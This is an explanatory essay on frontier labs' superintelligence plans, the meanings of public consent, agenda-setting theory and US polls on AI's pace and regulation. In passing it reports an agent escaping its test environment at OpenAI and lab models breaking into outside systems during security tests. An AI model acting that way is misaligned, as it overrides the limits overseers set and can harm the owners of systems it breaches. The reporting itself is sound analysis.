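# Frontier AI development and public consent: how the gap between AI labs' plans and public opinion reaches legislatures

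## What the labs plan to build and what public consent could mean

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their leaders say they are working toward superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and some expect it within a few years. Most poll respondents say that AI is moving too fast and that they want government to keep it under control. In the United States, a company needs no federal license to train a superintelligent system.

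Public consent here means that the people affected by the labs' plans have authorized them, either directly or through representatives. Since 2023, the dispute over who has authorized what has come up in congressional hearings, state bills, local ballots, election campaigns and the UK Parliament.

### The building plans

The ambition is old, and the labs never hid it. OpenAI's mission statement, as Time quoted it in 2024, commits the company to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind wanted to solve intelligence and then use the result "to solve everything else". Since then the vocabulary has moved up a notch. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, now argues for broadly available "personal superintelligence", as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* in the summer of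 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in a 2024 essay described the geniuses as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks such systems are likely if the scaling laws hold for only another year or two. (Scaling laws are the observed regularities by which more computing power yields more capable models.)

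These three descriptions refer to different things. OpenAI's is about economic value, Amodei's is about expertise, and Zuckerberg's is about who gets to have the technology. The lack of a shared definition does little harm in a manifesto but more in a statute, which has to specify what it forbids.

The labs' chosen route is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. The next step is for it to propose experiments, run them and interpret the results, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next and the supply of human researchers no longer limits the pace. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave dates of September 2026 for an automated research "intern" and March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher. By June 2026 the wording had softened. In their plan *Built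 for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still list an automated AI researcher first among the company's three goals, but they now predict only that by March 2028 AI may be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside people. They add that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". The Decoder's article *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* noted the change but left open whether the reasons were technical or societal.

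In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* again named the automated researcher as the company's top priority, this time together with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". The second goal implies that people might otherwise drop out of the loop. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development.

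Anthropic's spending plans are easier to establish because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Its November filing lists about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, most of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had just grown 47 percent in three months, though, so Anthropic won't be planning on that rate. Part of the total is also less firm, since $213.8 billion depends on contractual conditions or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which also reports that some payments extend to 2045.

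Much of this capacity would serve customers of ordinary products, so only part of the $895 billion would go toward superintelligence. The spending still bears on consent, because Anthropic signed these contracts before any legislature had settled how far AI should go, and a later decision to stop or slow down would leave someone to pay for them. OpenAI is in a similar position. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributes it to a belief in universal prosperity.

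### The labs' reasons, and what they say about control

AI's builders describe it as dangerous, and nearly every account of why they build it anyway puts the benefits first. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone with a relative in that position, delay means lives lost, and an argument for public consent has to address this because people who are ill now also have a stake in the decision.

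Lab leaders also appeal to competition. In a 2024 op-ed, covered in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024), Altman said the world faces a choice between democratic and authoritarian control of the technology. Amodei likewise warns that holding back may simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Anthropic's distinctive claim is that safety-minded firms should be among the leaders in AI. The argument is roughly that somebody will build powerful AI, and that how dangerous it is depends on how it is built, or as Amodei (2026) puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the choices of the builders and "the societies that govern it". A careful company at the frontier can force its rivals to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". To stay at the frontier, the company must also earn revenue and move fast.

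Nearly all of this argument depends on its first step, the claim that superintelligence is coming regardless. If that is true, a public refusal in one country only changes who builds it, and asking for consent seems irrelevant. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacks the paired claims that the technology is inevitable and that only its makers can keep everyone safe from it. The objection has some force, because the labs' own spending is part of what makes the outcome look inevitable. But it doesn't resolve the problem of foreign competitors, which American legislatures cannot shut down. By September 2026 Amodei had changed his position, arguing that "we must slow the pace" of capability gains so that risk prevention can catch up, which assumes that someone can control the pace.

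OpenAI published its fullest account of public control so far, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, 2026. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that the labs agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that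 gives up human control.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Constantin also reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause carried "a real competitive cost". OpenAI's argument for shared rules seems fair, because a lab that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors.

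The statement is more about control than consent. Control means people can still steer or stop an AI system once it exists, while consent means they agreed to its being built. A few companies could build a perfectly controllable superintelligence without anyone else's agreement. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and leave society to decide only how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, not whether to keep building.

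OpenAI's leaders have gone further than this elsewhere, and for years. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever held that the public should set the limits and goals of such systems democratically, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They admitted that they did not yet know how to design the mechanism. In his April 2026 principles, Altman asked that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes", and not by the labs alone. In July, according to Axios, he wanted government to hold the tools for pacing AI and decide whether to use them. In an August interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he said he wanted people to "deeply control the future". If these statements are sincere, OpenAI's leaders accept the main point about who should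 decide. The statements don't specify which body would ask for the public's consent, in what form, or what OpenAI would do if the public refused.

### Four things that people call consent

Part of the trouble is that the word covers at least four different things.

- **A favorable poll answer.** A respondent picks from options that a pollster wrote. The answer binds nobody, and the respondent may have given the matter thirty seconds' thought.
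- **Use of the product.** Someone opens an account, accepts the terms of service and keeps coming back.
- **Permission from elected representatives.** A legislature, or an agency acting under its authority, allows a thing to go ahead, usually on conditions.
- **Agreement by the people who bear the risk.** Those whom the project could harm know what it involves, could refuse, and accept it anyway.

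Polls are a weaker guide to public opinion when their subject does not exist yet. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thinks of AI "as chatbots and better search". If so, favorable or hostile answers about AI are little evidence of what people think about superintelligence, unless the pollster explained what was meant.

Use is the easiest form of consent for a company to claim, because it can count its users. OpenAI has about a billion, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discussed whether that is a disadvantage. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed, at most, to the chatbot, and not to whatever else the company plans to build. Sam Altman's principle of "democratization" covers two different things, access to AI for everyone and democratic decisions about it. The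 Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, observed that the principle emphasizes access, which lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralization.

People's use of AI may also not be voluntary. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, argues that software developers can decline AI coding tools only in the sense that they can decline to be employed, because colleagues who use the tools will outdo them on every measure their managers track. O'Shei overstates this, since plenty of use is idle and voluntary, but the objection has the same structure as one the philosopher David Hume made in 1748. Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government merely by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the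 captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea.

Unlike poll results or people's use of AI, permission from elected representatives is binding, can carry conditions, and comes from people whom voters can punish. Electricity, which Altman and Pachocki invoke, is a decent example. Power lines reached most American farms only after Congress passed the Rural Electrification Act of 1936, which provided public loans to cooperatives that farmers joined. When no law forbids an activity, a company may lawfully go ahead, but the legislature's silence does not amount to authorization. Representatives also answer only to their own voters, while a risk of losing control of AI would extend to people in other countries.

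Agreement by those at risk is the most demanding of the four standards. It is usually applied in medical ethics, where a researcher has to tell volunteers what a trial involves and they can decline or withdraw. If everyone on Earth had to agree, one refusal could block anything, including a cure that billions wanted. People who take this standard seriously for AI therefore tend to look for a collective procedure to replace individual agreement, and they then have to defend that procedure. The "strong public buy-in" that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for is weaker still. It means broad support, which is closer to a poll answer than to a volunteer's consent.

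The four kinds of consent can conflict for the same person. More than a billion people use AI, while majorities in polls say it is moving too fast. A nurse might write up shift notes with a chatbot every evening because the hospital bought it, and also tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. This nurse has consented as measured by use but objects as measured by the poll. The two are consistent, since the nurse may like the note-taking and not want the rest. The nurse's senator has never voted on the matter, and no one has explained to the nurse what risk superintelligence might carry or asked whether that risk is acceptable. A lab executive who cites usage figures and a campaigner who cites polls can therefore both be quoting true numbers, but neither number shows that the public has authorized the labs' plans.

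### How an opinion reaches a legislature

Representatives can give permission only if they take up the issue, and they never take up most of what the public wants. Political scientists describe this with two terms, salience and agenda-setting. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. A voter can want AI slowed down but never think about it when voting. Agenda-setting is the process by which a condition in the world becomes something lawmakers act on.

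The standard account of agenda-setting is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Over four years in the late 1970s, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in and around the US government. He found that policymaking runs in three parallel streams, each largely on its own schedule, rather than moving in order from problem to solution to decision.

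In the problem stream, people come to see a condition they had put up with as a problem that someone ought to fix. This shift can come from statistics, complaints about an existing program, or a crash or scandal that officials cannot ignore (a "focusing event"). In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue over them for years, often long before anyone wants them. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable, and compatible with the values of the people who would have to adopt them. The politics stream consists of elections, turnover in office, pressure from organized groups, and what Kingdon calls the national mood. Officials judge that mood from letters, meetings and activists at least as much as from surveys, which is one reason they can overlook a lopsided poll.

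Action becomes likely when the streams meet. A crisis or an election opens a "policy window". A "policy entrepreneur", someone willing to put time and reputation into a proposal, then attaches an existing solution to the newly urgent problem while the politics allow it. Windows close quickly, so if no one has a workable proposal ready, officials do something smaller or wait for attention to move on.

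The events of July 2026 fit the scheme quite well. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Proposals were already circulating or appeared within days. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release, and Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing. According to Axios, the incidents turned these proposals from thought exercises into an urgent policy fight. But the White House was preparing a voluntary review process at that point, so the open policy window did not guarantee that the strongest proposal would be adopted.

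Anthropic's earlier lobbying, as Amodei describes it, resembles Kingdon's theory put into practice. Amodei writes that because AI's radical effects had not yet arrived, safety advocates pushed for measures such as transparency laws, which would give some view of what was coming and "tee up a fast reaction in the future". But Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in that time.

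A known weakness of Kingdon's model is that it explains laws much better after they pass than before, because almost any law that has passed can be described as three streams meeting. It also explains little about who wins once an issue is on the agenda. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) is more useful for that. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that interested managers greatly and almost everyone else very little. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, under left-wing and right-wing governments alike. Lawmakers deferred to them as the experts, left the details to informal working groups that business people dominated, and heard from no voters. On executive pay, which newspapers had made into a public grievance, the same managers' expertise and access helped them much less, because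 politicians could now gain by opposing them.

Business therefore prevails more easily when voters pay little attention to an issue. For AI, this implies that whether any of the people who want a slower pace would change their vote over it matters more than whether they make up 60 or 75 percent of the public. The managers in Culpepper's cases mostly wanted the same thing, whereas AI companies disagree publicly about open models, testing and pace, so a lawmaker on almost any side can find a company that agrees.

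### Whose preferences predict policy

In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page statistically tested different groups' influence on policy. They gathered 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether respondents favored a specific change in national policy, and checked whether each change took place within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who represented economic elites. They also scored whether 43 powerful interest groups favored or opposed each change.

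Average citizens' preferences alone predict policy fairly well. But they correlate at 0.78 with those of the affluent, so Gilens and Page put both into one model with interest groups' positions, scaling each measure from 0 to 1. The coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups, and 0.03 for average citizens. The last is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so average citizens' preferences add almost nothing to the prediction once the model accounts for the other two groups. The status quo also had a large advantage. When 80 percent of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

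The main reply is that the two income groups seldom disagree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017) and found that majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed in about 90 percent of cases. On the 185 questions where they split, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a gap too small to amount to oligarchy. Peter Enns similarly argued in 2015 that if the two groups mostly want the same things, the middle is mostly represented, whichever group politicians listen to.

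Gilens and Page call that "democracy by coincidence" and are critical of it. Their results are compatible with those of Branham and colleagues. Gilens and Page's coefficients come largely from differences in degree, such as a proposal that half of the middle class and three-quarters of the affluent support, while Branham and colleagues count only whether a majority of each group supports a proposal. Because the two groups' preferences are so similar and the model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, the 0.03 coefficient is too uncertain to prove that ordinary opinion has no influence. The 43 percent figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on separating the influence of the affluent from that of the middle class. That figure alone is a good reason not to treat a large majority in a poll as a forecast of legislation.

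Another reason for caution in applying the result to AI is that the 1,779 questions mix subjects that dominated elections with others that hardly anyone followed. If Culpepper is right, an average across the two understates the influence public opinion can have on issues that get wide attention and overstates it on issues that get little.

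## What opinion polls show about the pace of AI and superintelligence

In a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, 41 percent supported developing AI further, 22 percent opposed it, and the rest took neither side or didn't know (Zhang and Dafoe 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*). Before answering, respondents read a short definition of AI and five of its uses, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis.

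In the same survey, though, 82 percent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Support was also lower for technology closer to what frontier labs now plan. Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person does. 31 percent supported building it and 27 percent opposed it. About a third expected it to be bad for humanity, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", which covered possible human extinction. The median respondent gave it a 54 percent chance of arriving by 2028.

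### The change since 2018

Pollsters who repeat their own questions give the clearest evidence of change. Quinnipiac University asked about AI in April 2025 and again in March 2026, when it interviewed 1,397 adults by dialing random phone numbers. According to Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent.

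Americans used AI more over the same period, even as they came to like it less. The share who had researched something with AI rose from 37 to 51 percent. Some of the industry's supporters had hoped for the opposite, including Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In his introduction to a poll by Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), *What does the public think about AI?*, he hoped that support would grow as more Americans tried AI and found their worst fears had not come true.

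Much of the decline in opinion since 2018 is recent, though. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48 percent of US adults expected more good than harm from AI and 31 percent expected more harm. In its surveys with Bentley University, Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults. Since opinion changed this much in a year, it could shift again.

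### Opinion on pace and regulation in 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

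Other pollsters got different figures for "too fast", but the ranking was the same wherever they published all the answers, with "too fast" first and "too slow" last. In May 2026 The Economist and YouGov found 71 percent saying "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports 57 percent, with 26 percent choosing the right pace, 2 percent too slow and 15 percent not sure. Leaving out people who were not sure raises Blue Rose's figure to 67 percent, close to AP-NORC's. Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI instead of its development, and six in ten said it was moving too quickly.

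Party differences on pace are moderate. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing "too quickly". In 2018, by contrast, Zhang and Dafoe found that Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, even after controlling for income, education and other traits. The two questions differ, so the size of the shift is unknown. It may partly reflect who holds office, since President Trump has argued against slowing AI down and 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

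Pollsters disagree much more about age. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried than people over 60, whereas the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found concern rising from 41 percent among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73 percent among those 65 and older. Quinnipiac found roughly equal concern in every generation, but the youngest respondents were the most pessimistic about jobs. Perhaps younger people worry about employment and older people about the technology in general. People can therefore cite a poll to lawmakers whether they claim that the young or the old are the natural opponents of AI.

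For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, the firm SSRS surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said it had done about the right amount, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (77 percent), independents (72 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) said it had done too little. Even among the few people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent wanted more regulation.

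A University of Wisconsin survey suggests that many Americans see AI as risky without rejecting it outright. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 2,519 adults questioned online in October 2025. It found that 48.6 percent rated AI as highly risky for society, 24.1 percent rated it as highly risky for themselves, and 61.2 percent supported research involving AI. Asked whether creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, 49.5 percent disagreed and about 27 percent agreed. A majority can, without contradiction, support continued AI research and believe that its products are dangerous and that companies are moving too fast.

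People also expect a narrower set of benefits from AI than the labs advertise. Annenberg found that 57 percent expected AI to help medical research, the benefit Dario Amodei stresses most, but only 19 percent expected it to help the economy. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose poll of slightly more than 2,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed a world without work and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo points out that these were the hopeful scenarios. If the answers are sincere, a lab that solves the safety problem will still not have secured public consent, because many people object to the intended outcome as well as to the risks of pursuing it. However, it's hard to know how firmly anyone holds a view about a world without work when nobody has lived in one.

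### Who should oversee AI, and at what cost

Americans agree much more on the need for AI oversight than on who should provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025 through the American Life Panel, a standing group of respondents maintained by the research institute RAND. Respondents rated how important it was, on a ten-point scale, that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Of these, 48 percent chose ten and 78 percent chose six or higher.

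They then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated that for each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23 percent higher. People more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government and private firms instead. People most worried about safety and people most worried about China may therefore both want oversight but oppose each other's bills.

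Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. They may be right, but people who distrust every option would give the same answer. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Fox News found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. The difference matters to a legislature because people who distrust every option may be less willing than people with no opinion to accept whatever agency Congress creates.

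Slower development could also have drawbacks, and the one most often named is losing the lead to China. Gallup polled Americans on this trade-off together with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development. In the same poll, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

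The Gallup question presented slower development as a drawback but didn't mention how it might affect the American lead. In a 2024 poll, Dupont and colleagues asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, and told them that the responsible course could mean a slower pace and China or another country moving ahead. More people chose the frontier, by 43 to 35 percent. In a Fox News poll reported in Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters favored careful development and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead. That question mentioned China as a reason to hurry, but respondents didn't have to accept losing to China in order to choose caution.

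A shift in opinion between 2024 and late 2025 may explain part of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Most Americans want safety rules and also want to stay ahead in AI, and polls with separate questions on each don't show which they would give up.

### Comparisons outside the United States

Comparable figures are scarcer outside the United States. Zhang and Dafoe took their question about careful management from a 2017 EU survey, in which 88 percent of respondents agreed, compared with 82 percent in the United States. In Australia, Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that 69 percent chose strict rules when the only other option was minimal rules, but a balanced approach was the most popular choice when it was offered.

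In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was about half in the United States and Italy but only 16 percent in South Korea. Americans are thus among the most worried, and a claim that "the public" rejects the labs' plans needs to specify which country's public. Superintelligence would also affect South Koreans, some of whom may want it sooner.

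### Samples and sponsors

AP-NORC and Quinnipiac use probability samples, in which people are selected at random and every household or phone number in the pool has a known chance of selection. Many other pollsters use opt-in panels of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for small payments. These pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote, but weighting cannot correct for whatever else makes a person join a panel. This is a particular worry in polls about AI, because people who take online surveys for money probably use technology more than average.

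The type of sample does not seem to explain much of the difference between polls on the pace of AI. Blue Rose and YouGov both use web panels, and their figures of 57 and 71 percent fall on either side of AP-NORC's 64. Opt-in pollsters' published margins of error deserve less trust than they usually get, because the standard formula assumes random selection. But a gap of 56 points between "too fast" and "too slow" is too large for ordinary sampling problems to produce.

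Sponsors have more influence through the questions they choose. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to an outright ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21 percent. The standards option listed protections against bioweapons and loss of control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for any illegal activity. Supporters of light regulation would be unlikely to describe their position that way and might instead mention existing liability law or cures that could be lost to delay. To its credit, the institute published its full wording, so readers can see this problem.

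Its statements about control drew even larger majorities. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. These figures are probably too high, because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement in a survey. They are also weak evidence of what people would give up for these safeguards, since an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks.

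Yet the advocacy group did not always get the more alarming result. It found that 56 percent of voters were more concerned than excited, while Quinnipiac found that 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement in separate questions, so a person could report both, while the advocacy group asked people to place themselves on one scale. Here the question format affected the results more than the sponsor's sympathies did.

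The gap between Democrats and Republicans also depends on the question. It was only a few points on the institute's main safety items, but 22 points on AP-NORC's question about pace and 24 on Annenberg's question about whether government has done too little. The Annenberg gap is probably due to the fact that answering "too little" means criticizing the government in office, which Republicans are less inclined to do under a Republican president. The parties agree more on what should be true of AI than on whether current policy falls short, and the second question is closer to what Congress votes on.

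Advocates take such numbers directly to lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll in which 68 percent supported a federal bill to ban superintelligence. In a memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen warned that lawmakers aligned with the industry were "on the wrong side of public opinion". Public Citizen is right that voters want more regulation, but it goes too far in claiming that they overwhelmingly oppose AI's development, since 61 percent supported AI research in the Wisconsin survey.

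### How wording changes the results

The best-documented test of how wording affects poll results concerns a pause in AI development. In March 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. YouGov tried three versions of a question about the pause and found 58 to 61 percent support and 19 to 23 percent opposition. To test how well that result held up, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults nearly the same question, but wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, without giving the number, and briefly described the contrary view of other leaders. After adjusting the results to match the US population, it found 51 percent support and 25 percent opposition.

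Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. That's plausible, but one of YouGov's three versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60 percent support. The difference could also be due to the missing number of signatories, the different samples, or chance. Even under the least favorable wording, twice as many people supported the pause as opposed it, so it's fairly safe to conclude that more people favor a pause than oppose it, though the size of the margin is uncertain.

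Other comparisons showed larger differences between polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55 percent said yes. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked the question in very similar words, and 70 percent said yes. The gap was even larger on AI's overall effect. Only 9 percent of Monmouth's respondents expected more good than harm, compared with 48 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may make people think of hostile robots, and Rethink Priorities offered a finer scale of answers.

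Blue Rose's own polling shows the same instability. When the firm asked about AI's "long-term impact" on society, 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic. When it asked about AI's "future development", 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. Someone citing these results could accurately report either that pessimists outnumber optimists about two to one or that Americans are almost evenly divided.

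Support for stopping AI altogether depends most on the alternatives a poll offers. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette at the end of September 2026. In it, 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. That is more than twice the opposition to high-level machine intelligence in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, although Bryson Gillette described a more powerful technology. The table compares this result with others on halting AI.

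| Source | Position offered | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Ban new AI research now | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, against mandatory standards | 21% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, against no regulation | 63% |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Teslo, November 2026 | Push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
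| Teslo, November 2026 | Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

The two AI Policy Institute rows are the most informative, because the same people answered both questions and only the alternative to a ban changed. About two-thirds of the ban's supporters stopped choosing it once standards were an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of the people who would push Blue Rose's button may also prefer a milder option that the question did not offer. A campaigner can fairly say that most people prefer a ban to doing nothing, but not that most people want a ban.

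### What respondents know about the labs' plans

People can agree to a risk only if they know what it is. The best direct measure of this knowledge is from Dupont and colleagues, who found in 2024 that 44 percent of Americans were unaware that leading labs were trying to create superintelligence. Only 23 percent thought the attempt was a good idea. In the same poll, 28 percent believed that an AI as smart as a human already existed. So some respondents who rejected superintelligence had just learned of the plan from the pollster, and others thought much of the work was already done.

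Awareness has very likely grown since then, as lab leaders have discussed superintelligence in public and AI has become an issue in major election campaigns. By early 2026, 78 percent of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. But people can hear about AI without knowing what the labs intend, and Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of adults felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI.

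People often answer survey questions about things they have never considered. In an experiment published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and around a third gave an opinion on it. Rethink Priorities warned that answers to questions about AI risk might be "pseudo-opinions" of this kind.

Poll answers about human extinction from AI seem to depend on whether the question sets a time limit. YouGov's question set none, and 44 percent of Americans said it was very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities added a time limit in its own survey, only 9 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. Some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. But if adding a time limit changes the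 answers this much, the 44 percent figure is poor evidence of a settled belief.

Quinnipiac's results don't support the idea that opposition to AI comes from ignorance and would fade with better information. Of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50 percent were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more often very excited, at 12 percent against 3 percent. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and some may have read about AI because they were already worried. Still, there is little reason to expect that explaining the labs' plans would make the public consent to them.

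### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In September 2026, a new organization led by Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom the AI industry targeted during his failed run for Congress, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI development, and that half of voters said AI was moving too fast. AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

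The two findings can both be true. It is easy for a respondent to say that the public should decide, particularly when the alternative is, in Gold's words, "billionaires in Silicon Valley", whom few people in either party would side with. Ranking issues is harder because putting AI higher means putting something else lower, and voters have other concerns, such as paying rent. A person may sincerely believe that the public has a right to decide about AI and never intend to use that right, much as most people who support jury trials do not hope to serve on a jury.

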